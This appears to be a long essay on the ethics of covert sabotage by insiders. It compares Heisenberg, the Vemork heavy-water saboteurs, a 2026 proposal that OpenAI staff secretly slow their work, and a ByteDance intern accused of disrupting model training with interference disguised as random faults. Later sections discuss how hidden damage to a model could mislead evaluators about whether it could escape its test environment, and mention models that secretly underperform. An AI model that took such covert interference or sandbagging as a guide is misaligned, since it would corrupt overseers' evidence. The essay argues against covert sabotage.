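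Heisenberg gave that lecture to officials in Berlin in February 1942. He explained that pure uranium-235 would be an immensely powerful explosive and that a reactor could probably make another such explosive. In June, according to the introduction to GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. The government dropped the idea of a wartime bomb but kept funding modest reactor research. Allied intelligence eventually worked this out, and the news prompted Joseph Rotblat to leave Los Alamos.

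### What the physicists said in private

In July 1945 the Allies took ten of the German physicists to Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. On the evening of 6 August they heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and at first most of them refused to believe it.

Weizsäcker soon suggested that they had failed because all the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed." Later that night Erich Bagge, a younger member of the group, told Diebner that Weizsäcker's claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Weizsäcker also said that they had all been convinced nobody could finish a bomb during the war, in which case they had no need to hold back.

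Heisenberg said that he had never thought they would make a bomb, and that at the bottom of his heart he was glad to be working on a reactor instead. But he also said that in the spring of 1942 they wouldn't have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers. This sounds more like reluctance to risk his reputation on an expensive project that might fail than like resistance. Bagge said more bluntly that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and got nothing, all the physicists would have lost their heads.

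The conversations also show the physicists thinking about how their story would sound to others. Walther Gerlach, who ran the project at the end of the war, wept in his room and feared that people in Germany would accuse the group of sabotage. He told Hahn that they must not let the English hear them say they should have done more. Weizsäcker privately accused Gerlach and Diebner of sabotaging the project, apparently as a complaint rather than praise. Such an accusation could ruin a physicist among Germans who had wanted to win, but it could also help him among the victors.

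On 8 August the ten agreed on a memorandum about their wartime work, in which they asserted that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that Max von Laue, the only one of them who had never worked on the project, later called this the *Lesart*, the agreed reading of events. In the 1950s Bagge and Diebner published an edited version of Bagge's Farm Hall diary, which gave the impression that the Germans had never thought seriously about building a bomb. The original entry complained that some of Germany's best physicists had not lifted a finger to help separate uranium-235. Bagge meant that his colleagues had been neglecting the problem, though his complaint can also be quoted to support the idea of a deliberate slowdown.

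The transcripts can't settle the matter. The Allies transcribed only the passages they thought important and reused the recording discs. Except for a few passages, only the English translation survives. The men were also frightened and exhausted, and some were drunk or in tears.

### Copenhagen and the warning from Houtermans

In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his mentor Niels Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen. Weizsäcker, who travelled with him, told the American broadcaster WGBH that they had hoped Bohr might act as a go-between for physicists on the two sides. Heisenberg came back from a walk with Bohr and said the talk had failed because Bohr hadn't understood.

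Heisenberg told the journalist Robert Jungk in a letter that he had proposed that physicists on both sides should not push the development of atomic bombs. In the same letter, reprinted in *Correspondence between Werner Heisenberg & Robert Jungk*, he conceded that with some exaggeration one could call this a proposal in Hitler's favour, because the United States had far better laboratories and so had more to give up. Jungk printed parts of the letter in his bestselling book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, which presented German physicists as having conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. Late in life, Jungk called the book an example of wishful thinking.

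Bohr read the book and drafted several angry replies but never sent them. His family released them in 2002 to prevent misunderstandings, according to the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* (2002). In the main draft, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had given him "the firm impression that, under your leadership, everything was being done" to develop atomic weapons in Germany. He also recalled Heisenberg saying he had spent the past two years almost entirely on such preparations. In another passage, Bohr suggested a kind explanation for their differing memories: as Heisenberg lost faith in a German victory, he might have forgotten what he had thought and said when he still expected one.

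The historian of science Gerald Holton concludes that Bohr contradicts every major point in Heisenberg's published account. The physicist Klaus Gottstein, in *New insights?* (2002), finds the two accounts complementary. Gottstein is right that a nervous man speaking vaguely for fear of the secret police could have meant one thing and conveyed another. Bohr's drafts were unfinished, and he wrote them at least fifteen years after the meeting, so they are better evidence of what he understood than of what Heisenberg intended. Neither account reports Heisenberg saying that he was slowing the work.

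One piece of evidence from the war itself does describe deliberate delay. In the spring of 1941 Fritz Houtermans, a Berlin physicist whom both the Soviet secret police and the Gestapo had imprisoned, gave a message to Fritz Reiche, a Jewish colleague who was escaping to the United States. Reiche passed it on in Princeton, and it reached an American official that April. According to the message, German physicists were working hard on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, who was trying to delay the work as much as he could because he feared the consequences of success. Houtermans added that Heisenberg could not disobey orders forever, so the Americans should hurry.

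Houtermans could not have invented this to impress the eventual victors, since Germany was winning in early 1941, when he sent the message. But the message went through several people before anyone wrote it down. Houtermans also worked in a different laboratory, and may have been guessing at Heisenberg's motives or generously assuming that they matched his own. The message contains no specific example of anything Heisenberg had done to delay the work.

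### The case for deliberate delay

In *Heisenberg's War* (1993), the journalist Thomas Powers made as strong a case for Heisenberg as anyone has, arguing that Heisenberg went beyond staying out of the way and in effect killed the German bomb. Powers used Houtermans's message as evidence of what Heisenberg wanted and the meetings of 1942 as evidence of how he achieved it. In a short version of the argument printed in The New York Review of Books, Heisenberg convinced officials that a bomb was too big, too expensive and too uncertain for a country at war.

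But this was also a reasonable estimate. Germany could hardly have spared the workers, and Allied bombers would have attacked any large plant. Even Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, accepts that the authorities gave up on building a bomb because it was impracticable in wartime. A physicist who gives an honest forecast isn't deliberately slowing the work, even if he is glad of its effect. And if Heisenberg wanted to discourage the officials, it was odd to tell them in February that a reactor could produce a new explosive. Powers's defenders can reply that other physicists knew this too, so he couldn't safely have hidden it.

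The historian Mark Walker gives a simpler explanation, which most historians think the transcripts support. Officials and scientists both expected a short war and believed that nobody could build a bomb in time to use it, so they never tried to build one on anything like the American scale. Walker found no conspiracy to keep the weapon from Hitler. Heisenberg's biographer, Cassidy, concluded that no source outside the disputed recollections shows Heisenberg to have been particularly troubled by the ethics of fission research (quoted in Sachs, 2001, *Heisenberg's message to Bohr*).

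Paul Lawrence Rose went much further than either in *Heisenberg and the Nazi Atomic Bomb Project* (1998), arguing that Heisenberg shared the outlook of German nationalism and failed because he had misunderstood the physics. The main evidence concerns the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosion. On the night they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg talked of tons, and Hahn asked why he used to say 50 kilograms. About a week later Heisenberg gave his colleagues a largely correct explanation. Rose thinks he had been wrong throughout the war and only then solved the problem. A supporter of Powers can say that Heisenberg had known the answer all along. It seems more likely that he had never worked it out carefully, because he didn't expect anyone to have the material, but this would leave open why he hadn't taken the trouble.

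Walker's account needs the fewest assumptions and fits most of what the physicists said before they had agreed on a story. Heisenberg may well have felt some relief, and perhaps less enthusiasm than he would have for another project. There's no good evidence that he did his work worse than he could have.

### Why a covert slowdown is hard to recognise

Heisenberg's project would have failed if he had secretly held it back, and probably also if he had done his best with the money and people he had. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about which he did. The same is true of most research that runs late. A slow worker may be resisting, but may also be tired, pessimistic, badly managed or not very good at the job.

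In principle, a record made at the time could settle the question by showing what someone meant to hold back and why. But such a record could convict them, so a careful person wouldn't keep one. After the danger has passed, people who held back and people who simply failed both have a reason to say they held back. Heisenberg complained to the interviewer Ermenc that a historian of the project had got nearly all the facts right but couldn't judge motives, because he couldn't imagine life in a totalitarian country at war. This is fair, but it also means outsiders have to take Heisenberg's word for his motives.

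Even the engineer may be unsure whether she is slowing the work on purpose. If she dislikes her project, she may lose interest in it, then notice that her poor work is holding it up and conclude that she has been resisting. She keeps her salary and her good opinion of herself, and nobody can check whether she has delayed anything. Resignation is harder to fake because she has to give up her job.

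### The 2026 proposal to OpenAI's staff

The LessWrong post *OpenAI employees* responded to a dispute over military use. Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts, and within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Goldman 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Altman publicly defended the deal that weekend but admitted that "the optics don't look good" (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

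The post's author, a self-described engineer, argued that OpenAI had agreed to help build what Anthropic had refused to build. By this account, the contract required human oversight of weapons only as far as the law did, and the government could interpret the law as it liked. The author thought that customers who cancelled would achieve little, because most of OpenAI's money came from investors, and that only the staff had real influence. The author didn't think staff had a duty to quit, only a duty "to stop doing good work", and reckoned that they would risk little by doing so, since anyone OpenAI fired could easily find another job. The post mentions only in passing that everyone might lose the race to build AI.

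Many readers disliked the post, including some who disliked OpenAI. One pointed out that Altman had publicly opposed the government's blacklisting of Anthropic and asked it to offer Anthropic the same terms. The author conceded that they had written the post quickly and might need to write a better one, but stood by the main point. There's no public sign that anyone at OpenAI took the advice, but there probably wouldn't be one even if someone had.

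Others objected openly. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on his blog, Windows on Theory (2026), that he would rather the company worked on science, health care and education first. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's offices. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that within about a week the company was negotiating with the Pentagon again to add safeguards, after an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public.

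### Is it worse than quitting?

The main objection in the replies was that the post treated leaving a job as a bigger step than deceiving one's colleagues. An employee who stays to slow the work lets her colleagues believe every day that she is on their side. One reader argued that every agreement includes an unwritten promise not to secretly use it to harm the other party. OpenAI's staff had no need to break that promise, because they could leave and most could afford to.

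Another reader answered that an employee sells certain work for a certain wage and doesn't promise to pursue whatever the chief executive wants. On this view, any wider loyalty she owes OpenAI is to its stated mission of benefiting all humanity, which she might serve best by working less. This is a good reply to the claim that she must work as hard as she can, but a much weaker defense of pretending to work hard, because her colleagues plan their own work around what she tells them. Parts of the post's advice would also have left innocent colleagues under suspicion.

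The objectors also argued that strangers can't easily verify whether someone cares about humanity, but can see whether she keeps her agreements. If she secretly turns against an employer she has judged to be evil, everyone else who deals with her has to wonder what she might decide about them. One reader thought it would be less bad to join OpenAI intending to do a poor job than to join in good faith and turn on it later, because turning shows that none of her past honesty can be relied on. That reader had considered joining with that intention but decided the case wasn't strong enough. In Williams's example, the colleague who urges George to take the weapons job recommends joining on much the same terms.

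### Did OpenAI break faith first?

The author replied that OpenAI had already broken the agreement by turning from a charitable project for everyone's benefit to profit and now to military work, so people had worked for it under false pretences. A critic accepted that this was a serious point and complained only that the original post hadn't made it.

The author compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Someone who keeps cooperating with a player who always betrays will lose every round. Another reader replied that real players make mistakes and misread each other. If each side punishes every apparent betrayal, a single misunderstanding can start an endless exchange of punishments, and each will feel that the other started it.

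A broken promise can release an employee from promises she made in return. If OpenAI hired her to do medical research and then assigned her to weapons, she could refuse the new work in good conscience. But this is a reason to refuse or leave, both of which she can do openly. It also applies only to people the company misled, and somebody who joined in 2025 knew that OpenAI sought profit. The employee's teammates, who would have to repair any work she did badly, may not have broken any promise.

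### Working to rule

Several readers thought the critics had confused deception with work-to-rule, a protest in which employees do exactly what their contracts and the rules require. Unions have long used it to pressure employers without a full strike. One reader thought work-to-rule was probably justified against an evil employer, but that secret damage usually was not.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't depend only on how much work somebody does. In an ordinary work-to-rule, employees announce the slowdown and managers know what they want. An engineer who tells her manager that she will no longer work weekends on a project she considers dangerous is slowing it openly. If she does the same amount of work but claims to be doing her best, she is slowing it covertly. A middle option is to quietly stop volunteering for extra tasks. This deceives nobody as long as she answers honestly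 if asked why, but it won't put much pressure on the company, because her managers may not notice that it is a protest.

### Would slowing one company help its rivals?

Other readers left aside whether the plan was honest and doubted that it would work. If the Pentagon's hostility crippled Anthropic and OpenAI's staff slowed their own company, the lead might pass to Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI. One reader trusted neither company's approach to safety and thought the slowdown would make things worse.

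Another reader compared AI development to a running race, in which removing two of the three fastest runners means the winner will take longer to finish. The remaining company would also be under less pressure to hurry, and DeepMind's chief executive claims to want a slower pace.

The comparison is sound within limits, but it also shows how little time a slowdown at one company can gain. If OpenAI is three months ahead of its nearest rival and its staff delay it by six months, the rival reaches the same point three months after OpenAI would have. The world gains only three months, and a different company now leads. If OpenAI was already behind, the slowdown gains no time directly. It may still ease the pressure on the leader, but if the best engineers get themselves fired and join the leader, as the post suggests they might, they may speed up the leader's work instead.

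Heisenberg would not have had this problem, since an opponent of Hitler would have wanted a German delay to help Germany's enemies. Few AI engineers can be so confident that they would prefer the rival to win. A slowdown can also affect a race if news of it leaks. Houtermans reported that Heisenberg was delaying the work, and in the same message warned the Americans to hurry.

An open delay helps rivals just as a secret one does, but rivals and their governments know about it and can respond by slowing down too. Staff at another company can follow the example of a public refusal, and officials can cite it when they propose a slowdown for everyone.

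### What poor work would do to safety

The safety engineer with the worrying logs is less able than most engineers to slow a project by working badly, because her work usually isn't what makes the next model more powerful. Suppose she needs four weeks to test a model properly and her manager has already fixed the date of the next training run. If she works at half speed, the run will probably start on time with half the tests done. Working slowly would delay the run only if the company had committed to waiting for her, and in that case she could openly withhold approval, as Tony Nissen did at OceanGate.

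One reader of the post said that doing alignment work badly on purpose was about the worst thing an employee could do. Another predicted that some staff would slow down while others carried on, which would make the systems less safe without delaying them. This seems especially likely if the most worried employees are the ones who stop working carefully. The company's ambitious engineers would then keep working at full effort while the people who check their work did not.

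If she tries to protect safety by deliberately doing her other work badly or by exaggerating the danger, and anyone discovers the deception, managers will have an excuse to ignore all her results, including the accurate logs. Part of her job is to find out whether models secretly underperform or mislead their overseers, and she can hardly ask a company to take that seriously while doing it herself.

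### Open delay and covert slowdown

Most of these objections don't apply to open delay. An engineer who refuses to prepare the next run, or says she will do only what her contract requires, deceives nobody, and her manager can still correct her if she is mistaken. He can also replace her, and the law may not protect her. But if the company has to replace several people who all give the same reason, it will find that reason harder to ignore, and it can't mistake their protest for bad work.

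A covert slowdown is much harder to defend at an AI company than in Nazi Germany, because an engineer at OpenAI can resign and immediately publish her reasons. Heisenberg told Jungk that under a dictatorship only people who pretend to collaborate can actively resist. Whether or not he resisted, he was right that an open protest might have got him killed and that no newspaper would have printed it. But Debye left and Laue never joined the project, so some well-known physicists could stay out of it without pretending to collaborate.

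One critic of the post allowed an exception if the fate of the world was at stake and the employee was far more certain of it than anyone could be about OpenAI's Pentagon deal. An engineer who fears loss of control may think she qualifies, but her few test runs can't make her that certain. Even if she became certain that the next run would end in catastrophe, working slowly would be a weak response, since it might delay the run by a few weeks at most. The delay would help only if she told somebody about the danger and they used the time to stop the run.

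## Sabotage from inside: the heavy-water plant at Vemork

Some of the Norwegians who supplied heavy water to the German uranium project tried to hold it back, though nobody has shown that Heisenberg did. Engineers at the Vemork plant in southern Norway spoiled production and sent plans of the building to London. In February 1944 they helped the resistance sink a passenger ferry that was carrying heavy water to Germany. Most people admire them, including many who would be appalled if an engineer secretly wrecked an AI training run. Anyone who wants to follow their example at an AI company needs to know which of their reasons apply there.

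### How the staff hindered production

Vemork belonged to Norsk Hydro, which used cheap hydroelectric power to make ammonia for fertiliser. In 1933 Leif Tronstad, a chemistry professor, and Jomar Brun, who ran the company's hydrogen plant, worked out how to produce heavy water there as well. According to the Nuclear Museum, Vemork became the first plant to make it on an industrial scale.

While Norway was neutral, Norsk Hydro could resist Germany openly. Early in 1940 its managers turned down a German offer for their stock of heavy water and let French agents take it out of the country. Germany invaded in April, took control of the plant and demanded more heavy water. According to the company's own history, its top managers eventually protested against a further increase. The Germans arrested the managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, in early 1943 and sent him to a concentration camp.

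Some of the staff had already begun to resist in secret. Brun, who managed the heavy-water unit, put oil into the equipment so that the liquid foamed and production stopped for a time. According to some histories, the foaming was sometimes worse than he intended, and he learned after the war that a colleague had been doing the same thing. Brun also sent photographs and sketches to London, where Tronstad was helping to plan an attack. He escaped there in the autumn of 1942. Alf Larsen took over as chief engineer and later helped the resistance too.

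The British first tried to attack the plant in November 1942 with soldiers in gliders. Both gliders crashed, and the Germans shot the survivors. In all, 41 men died. On the night of 27 February 1943, nine Norwegians climbed up to the plant and, using what Brun and others had told London, blew up the heavy-water cells without killing anyone. Worrall (2016) discusses the raid with the historian Neal Bascomb in *Inside the Daring Mission That Thwarted a Nazi Atomic Bomb*. Helberg, one of the saboteurs, recalls in *The Vemork Action* that the Germans closed off the surrounding mountain plateau.

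Vemork was producing heavy water again within months. In November 1943 American bombers attacked it and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. The bombs did little harm to the heavy-water cells in the basement, but the Germans decided to give up production and move what they had to Germany.

### The ferry

The shipment had to cross Lake Tinn on a railway ferry, also called Hydro. Knut Haukelid, one of the men who had raided the plant, decided that the shipment would be easiest to destroy on the ferry. Larsen and a few colleagues told him when the drums would leave, and the group arranged for the drums to cross on a Sunday morning, when the ferry had the fewest passengers. Haukelid and two other resistance men planted a bomb on board during the night. The ferry sank in deep water on 20 February 1944. Most recent accounts put the death toll at 18 (14 Norwegian crew and passengers and 4 German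 soldiers), though some older ones put it at 26.

The saboteurs knew that civilians would probably drown but couldn't warn them without giving away the plan. Larsen had met a visiting violinist who planned to take that ferry, and urged him to stay for the skiing. The violinist travelled anyway and survived. Larsen fled to Sweden with Haukelid after the sinking.

### What the saboteurs knew

Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage* explains that the Allies wanted to destroy Vemork mainly because they feared a German atomic bomb. But WW2 Days' *NORWEGIAN COMMANDOS HALT HEAVY WATER PRODUCTION* reports that British handlers didn't tell the 1943 raiders what the Germans wanted the heavy water for, or how the raid might affect the war.

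Haukelid recalls in his memoir, *Skis Against the Atom*, that by 1944 the engineers who were his contacts at the plant seriously doubted whether sinking the ferry was worth the reprisals that might follow. He radioed London for a decision, explaining that his group could not judge how important the operation was. London replied that destroying the heavy water was very important, and that it hoped this could be done without too disastrous results.

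The danger was smaller than London's reply suggested. German officials had given up in 1942 on building a bomb during the war. The ferry's cargo, much of it very dilute, contained the equivalent of about half a tonne of pure heavy water, and a working reactor needed something like five tonnes. An expedition raised one of the drums in 2005 and found that its contents matched the wartime records, so the shipment was genuine. The sabotage may have kept Germany from getting a working reactor, but it probably didn't prevent a German bomb.

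Whether it was wrong to sink the ferry depends on whether we judge by all the facts or by the evidence people had at the time, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Given all the facts, it's hard to justify drowning fourteen Norwegians to destroy a cargo that Germany could not have turned into a bomb. The case for sinking the ferry was much stronger on the evidence Haukelid had. British intelligence is harder to excuse, because some of its officers had concluded by early 1944 that German work had shrunk to small-scale research, though they might still reasonably have wanted to be sure.

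### The argument from defence of others

Most people think a bystander may use force against an attacker to save the victim. Ethicists and lawyers usually allow this only if the threat is grave and unjust, nothing less harmful would stop it, the harm done is proportionate to the harm prevented, and the defence has a reasonable chance of working. Many legal systems also require the threat to be imminent.

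The 1943 raid is easy to justify in these terms. A nuclear-armed Nazi Germany would have been a terrible threat, and the plant was Europe's only source of heavy water. Eriksen's arrest showed what open protest would lead to. The alternative to sabotage was bombing, which killed far more people and barely damaged the equipment.

Sinking the ferry is harder to defend because the passengers threatened nobody. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, distinguishes between harming people who have made themselves liable to harm, such as attackers, and harming people who haven't. Harming innocent people needs a much stronger justification, even when the harm is only a side effect. The saboteurs didn't want the passengers to die and chose a Sunday to reduce the number of deaths, but they still had to think the benefit was large enough to justify those deaths.

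A rough calculation shows how easily the sinking could seem likely to save more lives than it took. Suppose that a German bomb would have killed 100,000 people. Destroying the cargo killed fourteen innocent people, so it would have saved lives on average if it cut the chance of such a bomb by more than about one in 7,000. Almost anyone who took the German project seriously would have believed that it did. If the true reduction was closer to one in a million, the sinking killed more people than it could be expected to save, and no one in Rjukan could tell these probabilities apart.

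This weakness is far worse when the feared harm is human extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, a saboteur who expected to kill fourteen people could justify their deaths by reducing the risk by less than one in 500 million. Proportionality therefore does very little to restrain her, and almost all the restraint has to come from the other conditions and from asking how good her evidence is.

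### Delmas on covert resistance

Political philosophers have usually been more comfortable with civil disobedience than with secret resistance. John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent breach of the law by people who show their fellow citizens that they are sincere by accepting the legal consequences. Brun's sabotage does not fit this description, because he hid it and then fled.

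In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that "uncivil" disobedience can be justified. This includes acts that are covert, evasive, anonymous, destructive or deliberately offensive. She starts from principles that others have used to explain why people should obey the law, such as fairness, the duty to support just institutions and the duty to rescue people in danger. She thinks the same principles can require people to disobey when institutions cause serious injustice. People who helped slaves escape in the United States, for example, had to act in secret to succeed. Delmas thinks uncivil acts can also be justified in broadly legitimate democracies, though resisters must respect other people's basic interests, such as life and bodily safety.

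This is a convincing defence of Brun, and it shows that secrecy alone doesn't make resistance wrong. It helps the engineer at an AI company less, because Delmas is mainly concerned with serious injustice, whereas the engineer's manager has taken a risk in good faith. The engineer could answer that it is unjust to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. That's a reasonable view, but then part of the injustice is that a few people at a company are deciding for everyone, and she would be doing the same if she secretly destroyed the model.

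The legitimacy objection is that people disagree about which risks are worth taking, and a saboteur gives her own judgement more weight than anyone else's. Delmas can reply that existing institutions may already ignore the people most at risk. This is often true, including for AI, since most people in the world have no vote in the countries where the leading companies work. But that is a reason to give those people a say, and the engineer has no better claim than her manager to speak for them.

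Another objection is that nobody can question a saboteur who stays hidden, or make her repair a mistake. Some activists have avoided this problem by damaging property openly. In 1980 eight American peace campaigners hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles and waited for the police to arrest them. An engineer could do something similar by shutting down a training run without permission and immediately telling her manager what she had done and why. She might still be wrong or be breaking the law, but the company would know what had happened to its model and could respond to her reasons.

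### From an occupied plant to a lawful company

The threat that the engineer fears could be at least as grave as a German bomb, but it is much less certain than the threat at Vemork seemed. The Allies knew that a hostile government had seized the plant and wanted more heavy water, which had an obvious use in nuclear research. They still overestimated the danger, even with spies and some of the world's best physicists to interpret the evidence, and the engineer has much less evidence and help than they did.

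The condition of necessity differs most between occupied Norway and the United States today. The Germans sent Eriksen to a concentration camp, and no court or newspaper in occupied Norway could help him. An American engineer who objects may lose her job and perhaps be sued, but she can complain to a state attorney general, speak to a legislator, or resign and explain why on the same day. Before the invasion, Norsk Hydro's managers were in a similar position, and they kept the heavy water from Germany by legal means.

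She can fairly object that these channels are weak. California's Attorney General has no power under SB 53 to halt a training run, and the run might start before anyone in Washington has read her letter. The necessity defense allows for this, because a remedy that can't work isn't a real alternative. But she has to try the remedies or have good evidence that there is no time. A remedy hasn't failed just because the result disappoints her, as when a regulator examines her logs and disagrees with her.

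Sabotage is also much less likely to succeed at an AI company. Vemork had no European substitute, and each attack on it set Germany back by months. An AI company can usually restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and its rivals carry on in the meantime. Sabotage would therefore probably gain a short delay.

Haukelid was also working for a government in exile that most Norwegians regarded as their own, and for its British allies. When his group had doubts about the ferry, he consulted his superiors. The engineer has no comparable authority behind her, and she can't ask a public body for approval without revealing the plan.

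All the conditions could still hold in an extreme case, where the evidence was overwhelming, the run would start within hours, and managers had cut off every way to call for help. Even then, it would be better for the engineer to stop the run openly, if she could, than to damage it in secret, because other people could use the time she gained. There would be a case for secrecy only if those in charge would restart the run and silence her. A company like that would be much more like an occupying power than any AI company is now.

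### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far has concerned one engineer, but many people at a large company could damage a training run. In the earlier case, nineteen engineers rightly judged a project safe and the twentieth stopped it anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is likely even if everyone is well-meaning and unbiased.

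Suppose that sabotaging a run would in fact do harm, and that each insider independently has a 10% chance, *p*, of misjudging it as good. The chance that any one of them holds back is 90%. The chance that all *n* of them hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

With five people this comes to 41%, and with twenty, 88%. The figure rises even though no one has become more reckless, because the group does whatever its most mistaken member thinks best.

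More people also make it more likely that somebody will carry out a *good* act, but only slightly, because one careful person would probably have done it anyway. The figures below assume that each insider has a 90% chance of recognising a good act.

| People who can act alone | Chance that someone carries out a harmful act | Chance that someone carries out a good act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
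| 5 | 41% | more than 99.9% |
| 20 | 88% | more than 99.9% |

Going from one person to twenty raises the chance of harm by 78 percentage points and the chance of good by only 10. When harmful and good opportunities are equally common, letting each of the twenty act alone is worthwhile only if a good act does nearly eight times as much good as a harmful one does harm.

The problem resembles one in auctions. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since the other bidders all thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a saboteur whose equally informed colleagues have not acted should suspect that she has overestimated the benefit.

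Bostrom and colleagues also apply the idea to people who can each *spoil* a project that needs everybody's cooperation, which fits sabotage closely. In another example, a plan is harmful, and the random errors in people's estimates of its value are typically as large as the harm it would do. With only four people who can act alone, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half.

The calculation holds only if people make their mistakes independently. Engineers at one company read the same logs, talk at lunch and follow many of the same writers. If they all made the same mistake, the chance that someone acts would stay at 10% however many engineers there were. The true figure for twenty engineers is therefore probably between 10% and 88%, and its exact value matters less than the fact that it rises as more engineers are involved.

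### Remedies, and the danger of silence

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel the bias. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest several ways to follow it.

One remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is far easier with a report or a refusal than with sabotage, since a saboteur who consults many colleagues is likely to be found out. Brun and the colleague who was also adding oil couldn't coordinate because each was hiding the sabotage from the other.

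If people can't share what they know, each can allow for the chance that she is the outlier. Before damaging a run, the engineer should imagine that everyone else who could do so has looked at similar evidence and decided against it, and then ask whether she would still think it right. The paper works out how cautious people should be in a simple case. If only one person is able to act, she should go ahead if the benefit seems greater than zero. If two people are able to, each should act only if the benefit seems to be at least about half the typical error in such estimates. With four people, the apparent benefit should be at least as large as the typical error.

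They can also leave the decision to someone else, for instance by obeying the law or holding a vote. If a vote is impossible, each can choose to act only if she thinks a majority would approve. She may keep her own opinion, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists who worried about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms agreed to suspend them until they could discuss the dangers together. They met at Asilomar in California the next February and agreed on safety guidelines. Haukelid similarly deferred to others when he sent his message to London, although they may have been wrong.

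If only the people able to sabotage a run get a vote, the voters are a small group of company engineers. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision would affect. This seems fairer for a danger that could reach the whole world, but the engineer can only guess how the world would vote, and people tend to assume that others agree with them.

One objection to conformity is that it can silence people who ought to speak. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that the original paper on the curse concedes that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. The original paper also says that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.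 It adds that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, because other pressures may have made people too obedient.

Those pressures are strong inside a company, as the silence of Thiokol's engineers at the end of the Challenger call suggests. If twenty engineers each privately think a training run is too dangerous, each may see nineteen calm colleagues, conclude that she must have misread the evidence, and keep quiet. Following the principle of conformity in such a company could make this worse, as the paper acknowledges.

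But this objection supports speaking up much more than it supports sabotage. If one of the twenty says what she thinks, the others can change their minds or correct her, whereas if she secretly corrupts the model, they learn nothing about her reasons and stay silent. People should therefore defer to the group much more when considering a secret act that is hard to undo than when giving an opinion to someone who can check it.

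### The intern at ByteDance

At least one AI company has already alleged sabotage by an insider, though not over safety. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models, Fortune reported. The intern was Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University.

ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, alleging that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). The company said he had disrupted a research project but not its official projects or other business. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely interns and rarely for so much.

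虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that the court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. The site adds that he also forfeited his wages as an intern, but Tian says the 500,000 yuan consists of those wages and some legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026. The court has not published its judgment, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

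Tian gave his side on a podcast that month. He said another intern kept shutting down colleagues' programs to take their computing power, and that the team's leader did nothing when people complained. He said he used a program written with ChatGPT's help to stop or freeze that intern's work about five times over roughly ten days. He called this immature and said he had answered violence with violence. He denied being short of computing power himself or harming anyone else's research.

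凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, compares Tian's account with a very different one in a statement from former colleagues. They say the interference lasted four or five months, affected two projects, and imitated random faults in software and equipment. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock. Tian allegedly attended their meetings to find the cause and changed his methods as he learned what they suspected. No court has confirmed these allegations.

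Tian's case is a warning even as he tells it. He says that others were being harmed unfairly, that a complaint failed, and that he took limited action to stop the person responsible. This is roughly the argument from defence of others, and he may have believed it. But a colleague could have told him that a quarrel over computing time didn't justify secret interference, and the leader could have ended the quarrel by changing who had permission to stop programs. Tian also conceded that the other intern had acted more openly, using an administrator's rights.

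### What hidden damage does to safety work

If the former colleagues are right, ByteDance's staff spent months looking for technical faults that didn't exist. Hidden damage to a frontier model could lead to a more dangerous mistake. Suppose an engineer corrupts a half-trained model so that it performs badly. Her company may conclude that the model is too weak to escape its test environment and decide it can relax the safeguards. When someone later repairs the damage, the model will be stronger than the company's test results indicate.

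Sabotage can also make a project look more dangerous than it is. A damaged model might behave strangely in tests, and safety researchers might spend weeks trying to explain a danger that the sabotage caused. If they publish the result, other companies may adopt the wrong precautions. Once somebody finds the tampering, nobody can be sure which earlier results to trust.

Companies would also respond by restricting access. Colleagues at ByteDance say they had opened their investigation to everyone involved because they trusted one another. A company that caught a safety researcher sabotaging a model would have good reason to stop letting safety teams change code, copy models or see early results. Outside evaluators could also lose access, though they had done nothing wrong.

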